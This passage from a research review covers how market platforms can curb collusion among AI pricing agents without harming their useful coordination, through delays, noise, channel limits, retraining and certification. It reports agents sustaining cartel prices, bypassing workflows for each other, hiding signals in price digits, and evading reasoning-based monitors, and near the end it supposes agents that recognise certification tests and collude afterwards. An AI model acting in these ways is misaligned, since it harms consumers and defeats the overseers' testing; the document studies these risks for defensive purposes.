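These delays are too short to stop patient sellers from colluding. In the running example, sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 per period can keep prices high even when reports are 11 periods old, so the platform has to delay them by 12. If a period is one step and the platform delays everything by that much, the second agent is right only 53 percent of the time. At a discount factor of 0.99, collusion survives a delay of 58 periods, by which time the report about the door is worthless. A platform that gradually lengthens the delay will therefore ruin fast joint work long before it stops patient sellers from colluding. With a delay of 59 steps, the second agent could be right 90 percent of the time only if the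 door changed no more than about once in 530 steps.

Noise does less damage in this example. If a public signal reports whether anyone cut prices, reversing 31 percent of the reports makes it too unreliable for even patient sellers to collude. The same error rate would leave the second agent right 69 percent of the time. But the sellers could overcome the noise by pooling several independent reports.

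Dropping reports at random hurts the team even less, because the reports that arrive are fresh. If 60 percent go missing and the second agent acts on the last one it received, it is right 88 percent of the time. Unfortunately, patient sellers can also cope with missing reports, since they need to detect only a small share of price cuts.

### Experiments with late, lost and false messages

Most experiments on this subject use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which a team learns by trial and error to earn a shared reward. In *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft, then tested them with delays in what each unit saw of the others. Some teams had trained without delay, while others had trained with random delays of up to six steps and learned to reconstruct the current situation from old observations. The table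 shows the percentage of battles won.

| Battle | Training | No delay | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units against 5 | Without delay | 99.7 | 64.6 | 26.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 units against 5 | With delay and reconstruction | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.1 |
| 5 units against 6 | Without delay | 84.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 units against 6 | With delay and reconstruction | 86.3 | 85.2 | 79.9 | 65.2 |
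| 6 units against 8 | Without delay | 92.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 units against 8 | With delay and reconstruction | 94.1 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 19.5 |

A platform that suddenly imposed a two-step delay on agents trained without one could therefore make them useless. Training with delays wasn't enough by itself, and teams that did only that won at most 1 percent of the two harder battles. Teams without reconstruction did much better if they received some undelayed information during training. They won 80 and 71 percent of those battles with a two-step delay, but only about 20 and 3 percent with a six-step delay. These figures overstate the harm from delaying only what teammates learn about each other, because the units also saw their enemies late.

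Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, delay only the messages between teammates, by one to five steps, and compare a late message with both no message and a timely one. A three-step-old report about the door is 26 percentage points better than guessing and 24 points worse than a fresh report. In their method, agents request messages only when the expected gain outweighs the loss from delay, and senders add predictions of what they are about to see.

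On a StarCraft map where teams depend heavily on communication, this method won 92 percent of battles under the mildest mix of delays and 73 percent under the most severe. The best of seven existing methods fell from 66 to 45 percent. Each figure is an average of only four training runs, and some of the weaker methods varied widely between runs. In another task, predicting up to five steps ahead, the length of the longest delay, helped, but predicting further ahead hurt, probably because errors build up.

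When information is delayed, prediction may help a team work together more than it helps colluders monitor each other. A unit's next position can often be predicted from its last few, but a secret price cut is hard to predict from past prices. Training a team to cope with delay could therefore reduce what it loses under a restriction without helping colluders as much, though neither experiment tested this.

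*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested four simulated agents that followed fixed rules and could not learn to compensate for poor communication. A coordinator sent each agent its next destination on a grid. The agents reached 96.7 percent of their destinations with perfect communication and 3.6 percent with none. When messages arrived half a second late, a delay of 10 to 15 decisions, the agents still reached 65.8 percent, probably because each destination stayed the same for many steps. Losing 80 percent of messages cut the figure to 10.0 percent. With the same losses, sending every message twice and falling back on the last one received raised it to 21.9 percent. When the agents' information about each other went 20 steps without an update, they reached 2.5 percent, no better than without communication.

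The same agents also pooled what they saw to detect objects. They scored 95.8 out of 100 whether or not they communicated, even when messages were late or missing. But outdated or false observations lowered the score to 14.0, because the team counted everything that any agent reported. In such a task, adding errors to messages hurts performance much more than blocking them.

*Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) reports that agents that learned to communicate over a noisy channel did considerably better on such channels than agents used to a perfect one. Lost connections can do little harm when agents use messages mainly to learn from each other. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025), agents shared the strategies they had learned. When 90 percent of links failed, both good and bad strategies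 spread more slowly, which smoothed out learning. When links worked, a single round of communication brought most of the benefit.

### LLM teams with less memory or fewer messages

LLM teams perform worse as soon as their information is split up, even if they can talk freely. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. For one model, success was 15 to 49 percent lower with two agents than with a single agent that had all the data. With 50 agents, it was 80 to 100 percent lower on the harder tasks. The agents often collected the information they needed but failed to combine it correctly. Partitioning information as a safeguard could therefore make teams less capable, though the three open models tested are well behind today's best.

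Teams of agents usually do worse without messages or memory. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), coordination fell more when teams couldn't communicate than when they lost their notes or their reasoning steps. Removing Gemini 3.1 Pro's notes lowered its coordination score from 17.5 to 13.1 percent but hardly changed its progress on the rest of the task. A plan made in advance doesn't always replace communication. In *AgentWorld* (2026), agents that had a shared plan but couldn't talk sometimes got stuck waiting for steps that depended on others, while agents without a plan acted on what they saw.

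How much a shorter memory hurts an agent depends on whether it can find the missing fact elsewhere. *When the harness decides success* (2026) tested this with a single agent that needed a fact from early in its task. The agent always answered correctly with its full history. With a shortened history, it succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5 percent of the time if it couldn't. A supervisor who wants to shorten message histories should first store lasting facts, such as specifications and decisions, where the team can look them up.

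Other restrictions don't make teams less successful. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents worked on the same software. Messages reduced conflicts between their changes, but an automatic merging step resolved most of those conflicts anyway. GPT-5 agents merged their work successfully in 27.9 percent of cases with or without messages, and Claude 4.5 agents did slightly better without them.

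Restricting messages can even help. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (2026) describes a filter for a Minecraft team that weighed each message's likely benefit against its drawbacks. The filter reduced the average number of messages from 51 to 14 and raised the success rate. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) reports that agents solving mazes did better when they exchanged only probabilities than when they could write anything. With unrestricted messages, they almost never succeeded, although one of the two models could solve more than 85 percent of the mazes when it saw the whole maze.

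Whether such a narrow format works depends on the task. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes whether a format can carry the necessary information from whether agents send the right facts and use what they receive. Suppose two agents have independent evidence about a fault that was initially as likely as not, and each puts its probability at 80 percent. Exchanging those two numbers lets them work out that the combined probability is 94 percent. But suppose a machine is faulty exactly when two sensors disagree, and each agent sees one sensor that is equally likely to read 0 or 1. Each agent's probability is then always 50 percent, so exchanging probabilities doesn't help, but exchanging the readings tells them whether the machine is faulty.

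Shortening the history that agents see can also make them cooperate more, which helps a team but is harmful in a market. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players earn more if they cooperate but each is tempted not to. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 99 percent of rounds when it saw one past round, 36 percent when it saw five and 23 percent when it saw ten. With no history, it cooperated in 47 percent. Six other models cooperated in at least 93 percent of rounds at every history length from one to ten rounds. A marketplace that cut its sellers' price history from ten periods to one might therefore make some models collude more.

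### When a restriction can separate good coordination from bad

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) counts coordination as collusive only if agents keep their payoffs above the competitive level by threatening punishment and an outsider ends up worse off than under competition. Warehouse robots that coordinate to avoid collisions don't meet that definition. But the definition concerns outcomes, and a platform has to decide in advance which information to withhold. It can block harmful coordination without also blocking useful coordination only if the two depend on different information.

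The simplest case is when useful and harmful coordination need different variables. Delivery agents from competing companies may need each other's positions to share a loading bay, but not each other's prices, so the platform can show positions and hide prices. Idowu and colleagues similarly suggest limiting messages to a format that covers only what the task requires and filtering free text. This approach fails if one variable serves both purposes. For example, if positions reveal which customers a company serves, the companies could use them to divide the market.

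Timing can also help a platform hinder collusion without hindering the joint task. Delaying a list of offers like Alberta's stops producers from using it the same day but leaves it useful for annual planning. If the joint task is fast and the collusion slow, as with the loading door, the platform should show the current state and withhold the history, so that robots can avoid a collision now but can't look up who broke an arrangement last month. This works only if the agents can't keep records of their own and don't punish each other immediately. Calvano and colleagues' agents sustained high prices while remembering only the previous period.

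In a third case, agents work with one group and compete with another. A company's purchasing and warehouse agents can share everything with each other, while the platform restricts what they learn about other companies' agents. If the useful work also crosses company lines, the platform can change the partners from one task to the next. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports that prices rise when learning agents keep the same partners, which suggests that changing partners could make collusion harder. Each new partner still has to receive the facts the old one knew, or the team loses them.

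If none of these differences exists, any restriction strong enough to stop the collusion will also damage the joint work. Changing how the agents learn may not avoid the problem. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that learners which consistently avoid inferior strategies end up pricing competitively in markets with two sellers. The paper leaves open how to design agents that still cooperate where cooperation is desirable, as in navigation or network routing.

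### Measuring both effects at once

To judge this trade-off, a supervisor would need an experiment that applies one restriction and measures both harmful coordination and task performance. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, although its main test adds a channel instead of removing information. Teams of LLM agents divided up jobs such as software tickets, normally in a discussion open to everyone. The researchers then also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they misuse it.

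Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models on the same ten problems with and without a private channel between two agents. Another model rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating was 0.51 higher with the channel. To measure actions, the researchers calculated how far each agent fell short of the best reward it could have earned, given the others' choices, and compared the pair with the rest of the team. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the uncertainty range ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The team's overall performance also changed little. Removing a private channel might therefore reduce collusive talk with little effect on the team's performance, though it might not reliably change what agents do. The experiment also can't show whether the privacy or the extra room to talk made the difference.

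*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured how often agents do each other favours that bypass the intended workflow. For Gemini agents, the rate was 87.5 percent with a full record of earlier interactions and 71 percent with no record. Removing the record slightly raised the rate for GPT agents and hardly affected DeepSeek's. Each result comes from only 20 runs.

None of the studies described here delayed or blurred what agents learn about each other and then measured the effects on both collusion and the task. But Nakamura and colleagues compared teams in which everyone could talk to everyone with teams in which agents could reach only some of the others. The fully connected teams came closer to the best possible result and were less prone to collude when two members had a private channel. In a related test, hostile agents spread false claims about their teammates' availability. Honest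 agents could often reject these claims when they were able to check them with others at most two links away. Limiting whom honest agents can talk to may therefore harm the task and help the colluders, so a supervisor would do better to close private channels and keep the shared one open.

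## Testing a restriction and watching it in use

After the removal test has shown which information the agents rely on, a supervisor can test a particular restriction in a copy of its own market. This second test has to show how much the restriction reduces collusion, how much it hinders useful work, and how strong it should be.

### The procedure

1. Fix the baseline and the measure of harm before running anything. In a simulated market, the supervisor can calculate the competitive price and the perfect cartel's price from the demand formula. It should record prices as well as profit gain, and write down the smallest improvement that would justify the restriction.
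2. Run the agents with and without the restriction, and change nothing else. A run is a whole simulated market, from a fresh start to the end. Prices within a run depend on each other, so 300 periods of one market count as one result.
3. Let the agents adapt. Q-learning agents should retrain under the restriction until their strategies settle. With LLM agents, people playing the owners should be free to rewrite the prompts and add tools, because real owners will. Colluding agents might learn to cope with a delay through training, as some of the StarCraft teams did.
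4. Repeat the forced price cut under the restriction, with learning paused. If prices are lower but the others still punish the cut, the restriction has weakened the arrangement without removing the threat behind it.
5. Measure legitimate performance in the same runs, such as completed sales, forecasting errors or finished tasks.
6. Vary the strength. A short delay can help a cartel that a long one would stop, so comparing one strength with none can mislead.

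The supervisor should also vary the mix of participants in the test. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers, the highest possible price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. AI agents keep the price high until a person takes over one seller's pricing and follows a simple no-regret rule. If that seller was earning no more than the median, the average price customers pay falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N, where N is the number of sellers, which is 0.52 with five sellers and 0.33 with ten. But if the remaining agents can detect the switch and adjust, the price can stay high however many sellers there are. Testing only copies of one agent may therefore overstate collusion in a mixed market, while using agents that can't adjust may understate it.

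### How many runs

Two runs of the same market can end very differently, so the supervisor needs enough of them to tell the restriction's effect from chance. The standard formula for comparing two averages is

runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²,

where an arm is one version of the market. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect that isn't there to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding one that is. Suppose profit gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the supervisor wants to detect a fall of 0.10. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 2.25, or about 36 runs with the restriction and 36 without it. Detecting a fall of 0.05 would take four times as many.

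The standard deviation depends heavily on the agents. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, it was 0.11 for untreated Q-learning agents, which would require 18 runs per arm. For the small DeepSeek model in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.3, which would require about 140 runs per arm. That experiment had 20 runs per condition, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.27 or more. A pilot of about ten runs gives a first estimate of the standard deviation.

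Testing several strengths takes more runs because each comparison could produce a false positive. If the supervisor compares each of five strengths against no restriction, and lowers the false-positive limit from 5 to 1 percent to compensate, each of the six arms needs 53 runs. With two LLM agents and 300 periods per run, the whole test takes about 190,000 model calls.

A restriction can have an effect even when a test finds none. With 36 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.07 either way, so a restriction that appears to do nothing might be raising profit gain by 0.07. Similarly, a test too small to detect a loss in task performance can't show that the restriction didn't cause one.

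### Why memory belongs in the test

How much history the agents remember can change the result as much as the restriction does. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse agents that learn like this:

1. Each agent has a belief about how the others respond to recent history, and plays close to its best reply.
2. After a long stretch of play, it checks the belief against what it observed. If the two don't fit, it draws a new belief at random.
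3. If they do fit, it usually keeps the belief but occasionally draws a new one anyway. The more it expects to earn, the less often it does so.

The agent with the lowest payoff is therefore the most likely to abandon an arrangement. Wang and Wu prove that if all agents explore by the same rule, then as these random changes become rare, the agents spend almost all their time in arrangements that maximize the lowest payoff. Competing in every period is still an equilibrium, but the agents don't stay there if another arrangement would give the worst-off agent more.

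Their theorem on recall, the number of past periods a strategy can depend on, follows from this. Longer recall never lowers the payoff the worst-off agent expects. An agent that remembers ten periods can ignore the oldest and do everything an agent that remembers nine can do, so longer recall only adds arrangements to choose from. The result is only approximate for actual profits, because the agents' beliefs may be slightly wrong.

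Wang and Wu then apply the result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember far enough back and rarely misread each other's output, there are learning settings under which every lasting outcome is collusive. With identical firms, profits can come very close to those of a perfect cartel. The firms may not need to remember for long. In the proof, their memory has to cover a price war long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating once. In the running example, cheating gains a firm 50 and each period of a price war costs it 40, so two periods are enough.

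The theorem shows that collusion can survive monitoring noise only when the noise is small. Each firm's output has to be reported separately, and the reports have to be accurate to within half a step between permitted outputs nearly all the time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover totals or anonymous data, and it gives no general figure for how much noise is too much. The agents also have to know how payoffs depend on everyone's actions, revise their beliefs at coordinated times, and restart the game repeatedly to collect data. Wang and Wu acknowledge these requirements and add that the number of situations to learn about grows quickly as agents remember more of the past.

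The theorem applies to this learning rule, and other agents may behave differently. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated much less when it saw more past rounds. A supervisor can't assume that either pattern will hold, so it should test each strength of a restriction at several memory lengths. The longest should match the longest memory an owner could plausibly give an agent, because agents can keep copies of old prices even if a platform removes them from its feed.

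### The airline fare case

Even a restriction that passes these tests can fail later, once firms find other ways to coordinate. In the early 1990s, US airlines distributed their fares through a computer system they owned, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP). A fare could carry a first ticket date, the earliest day anyone could buy it. An airline could post a higher fare with a future date, see whether its rivals posted the same, and withdraw it if they didn't, without losing customers. The Justice Department explained that airlines also used last ticket dates, the last days fares would be sold, to negotiate the end of discounts. According to Deseret News, the department accused the airlines of raising fares by a total of as much as half a billion dollars in this way between 1988 and 1992.

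The department sued eight airlines and ATP in December 1992. United and USAir agreed to settle that same day, and the others followed in March 1994. The second settlement, in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), ran for ten years and covered many ways of sending a signal:

- It banned first ticket dates. It allowed last ticket dates only in special cases, such as advertised promotions or matching another airline's date.
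- Airlines could no longer show each other their tags, the codes they used to group fares for processing.
- They could not use two footnote labels for the same content, or a label for an empty footnote, since the choice of label could carry a message.
- Fare codes could convey only the fare class and the conditions of sale or travel.
- ATP could not show an airline its rivals' fare changes before sending them to the reservation systems.

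Airlines could still see each other's current fares, and the settlement expressly allowed them to publish travel dates, which limit when a passenger can fly on a fare.

Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Prices fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Miller also looked at multimarket contact, which is how often the same airlines compete on different routes. Such contact can support collusion because an airline can answer a rival's fare cut on one route by cutting fares on another. The importance of multimarket contact declined and then recovered. Miller concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

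The timing suggests that scrutiny lowered fares more than the ban on signals did. Other changes in the affected markets could have contributed, and if the case also influenced fares in the comparison markets, the measured effect would be inaccurate. But the pattern is plausible, because the settlement removed an easy way to agree on new fares and left the airlines able to monitor each other. A supervisor should therefore be wary of judging a restriction by what happens while owners know they are under investigation.

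One permitted signal, the travel date, later caused trouble. In 2002, American Airlines changed the purchase requirements on some fares. According to Fox News, the government alleged that American reduced its risk by publishing stricter advance-purchase rules only for future travel dates. Presumably, American could see whether its rivals followed before the rules affected passengers about to fly. American paid $3 million, and the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004) states that it could no longer use travel dates when starting or matching fare increases. American called the matter a "technical dispute" and admitted no wrongdoing, Breaking Travel News reported. The restriction came when the original judgment's ten years were almost over. The Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. American Airlines*, dates the judgment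 to August 10, 1994, and the government's petition to August 6, 2004.

Airlines may also have moved their signals outside the fare system. *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2018) uses what airline managers said in quarterly earnings calls with investors to investigate whether they coordinated cuts in the number of seats on competitive routes through those calls.

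### Signs that agents have adapted

Agents that lose one source of information may find another, so a supervisor needs to watch parts of the market that the restriction doesn't cover.

New regularities in prices or bids are one sign of coordination. The marks in Alberta's offers and the codes in the FCC's auction bids were both hidden in the final digits. If a seller's final digits were random, about 10 out of 100 prices would end in a 7, give or take 3, so 25 would be very unusual. Real sellers have habits, such as ending prices in 9, so the supervisor should compare each seller with its own record from before the restriction. Searching for many patterns also produces false alarms. If a supervisor checks 1,000 harmless patterns and flags anything with less than a 5 percent chance of occurring randomly, it will flag about 50. A pattern should therefore reappear in new data before the supervisor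 acts on it.

Agents can also signal through timing. An agent might post a higher price when hardly anyone is shopping and withdraw it before morning, which would work much like a future first ticket date. A supervisor should look for offers that agents repeatedly change before customers can respond.

Prices that become more similar or more stable are another warning sign. In research that Sokol presents in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, Federico Ciliberto finds that airlines that compete on more of the same routes have smaller price differences and change their prices less. Falling costs or steadier demand can have similar effects, so these price patterns are a reason to investigate but don't prove collusion.

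Agents may also buy or collect substitute data, as Coles's rivals did by sending people past its stations. A platform can look for a jump in price searches after the restriction begins, especially from accounts that never buy anything. It can also require owners to report which data services and pricing software their agents use.

The most direct check is to test whether retaliation has returned. The supervisor can repeat the forced price cut in a simulated market every few months, and whenever an owner changes the model or its data sources, using the current versions of the owners' agents. In the real market, a platform could pay for an occasional one-day discount on a randomly chosen seller's product. If rivals cut their prices and keep them low after the discount ends, that would be worth examining, though some of them may just be competing for customers.

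To keep measuring the restriction's effect on prices, the platform can exempt a random part of the market, such as one in ten product categories. Without this comparison, the platform might credit the restriction for a price drop caused by a general fall in costs. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent that sells in both parts of the market can apply what it learns in one to the other.

### Changing how agents learn

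Some remedies leave the information in place and try to change how agents use it. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes CURB, a method that changes the agents' rewards during training. CURB compares how an agent prices after its rival charges a high price with how it prices after its rival charges a low one, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the difference. Suppose an agent keeps its price high 90 percent of the time after its rival charges a high price and 20 percent of the time after its rival charges a low one. The difference is 0.7, so at a penalty strength of 0.5 the agent loses 0.35 per period, or 35 percent of a seller's profit in a perfect cartel.

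The penalty removes the reason to retaliate, but two agents that always charged the monopoly price would never incur it. CURB therefore also adds made-up experiences to the training, in which an agent undercuts its rivals and nobody retaliates. In the experiments, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the made-up experiences alone hardly reduced it. Together they lowered the profit gain of two Q-learning agents from 0.88 to about 0.002 or 0.003, depending on the penalty. A separate test took agents trained with the penalty alone and forced one to cut its price. Its rival did not respond, whereas untreated agents followed each other's price cuts before their prices recovered.

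In a market where agents chose quantities, CURB also reduced collusion more than an information restriction did. Hiding the other agent's output behind a noisy market price reduced collusion only partly, while CURB at a strength of 0.5 brought the profit gain to zero. In the pricing market with three sellers, the same strength was needed to bring the profit gain close to zero.

The paper also proves that if the penalty is large enough, two agents can't settle on an arrangement that depends on punishment. But the proof requires a penalty strength at least as large as the gap between the highest and lowest possible profits. Calculated from the pricing market's demand formula, that gap is about 1 on a scale where a seller in a perfect cartel earns 1. The experiments used a penalty strength of at most 0.5, so the proof doesn't cover them, and only the simulations support the good results.

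CURB requires control over each agent's training, which a marketplace usually doesn't have. Owners would have little reason to adopt it, since it takes away collusive profits. In a real market, it might also penalise agents for responding to a shared fall in costs, because all sellers would lower their prices at about the same time. The experiments covered Q-learning agents, including versions that use neural networks, but not LLM agents.

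### Rewarding price cuts

A platform that controls how customers see products can reward sellers for undercutting their rivals. The economists Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest proposed two rules for doing this. Under the simpler one, the platform gives prominence to sellers with low current prices. The other also takes past prices into account, so a seller can keep an advantage after cutting its price.

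In the running example, suppose the simpler rule sends every customer to the cheaper seller, so that undercutting earns 200 instead of 150. Collusion then requires a discount factor of at least 0.71 instead of 0.56, but patient sellers easily exceed even the higher threshold. Now suppose the seller that undercut also keeps an advantage during the price war, earning 90 per period instead of 60. The threshold rises to 100/(200 − 90), or 0.91. If that seller could earn 100 or more per period during the war, the threat of a price war would not deter it from undercutting.

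*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* compared both rules with CURB. The researchers trained two Q-learning agents under each rule, then measured their prices in the market without it. The results therefore show what pricing behavior persisted after the rule was removed, not how well the rules work while they are in force. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

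| Training | First seller's price | Second seller's price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Prominence for low current prices | 1.45 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Prominence that also depends on past prices | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, penalty strength 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.003 |

The simpler rule almost eliminated the profit gain, but the second seller still charged 17 percent more than the competitive price. These rules don't require access to the agents, but the platform has to control which offers customers see and be willing to use that control to lower prices. A platform that earns a commission on sales may be unwilling to do that.

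### Certifying agents before use

A regulator could instead require every pricing agent to pass a test before it enters the market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues for this, partly because an agent's written reasoning doesn't show whether it is colluding. The researchers steered the small DeepSeek model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the strength and direction of the steering. But a model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent at every setting. Seven models used as judges also failed to track the change.

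Steering the agents toward competition cut profit gain from 0.44 to 0.01 and brought the average price to 1.49, close to the competitive price of 1.47. Fines imposed by a copy of the same model cut profit gain only to 0.39. The same steering method also worked at other price scales and in larger models from another family. An owner could therefore make some agents pass a test, but steering requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model normally lack.

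The paper leaves the design of a full certification to others but sets out some conditions for one. The tests should stay off the public internet and change often. They should measure actual prices and profits, require prices near the competitive level, and pair the agent with copies of itself as well as with known colluders and competitors. A certificate should apply only to a fixed prompt template, and extra instructions or further training should void it. Regulators would also have to choose between narrow certificates that cover one product and region and broad ones that cover a model in many uses.

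Certification requires control over who may enter the market and a way to check that the agent in use is the one that passed. A harder problem is that an agent may recognise the test, price competitively while it lasts, and collude afterwards. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which behaved differently in emissions tests. It suggests looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, because its answers and written reasoning may contain none. A supervisor testing an information restriction faces the same problem, so it should make the simulated market resemble the real one as closely as possible and compare the agents' behaviour in both.
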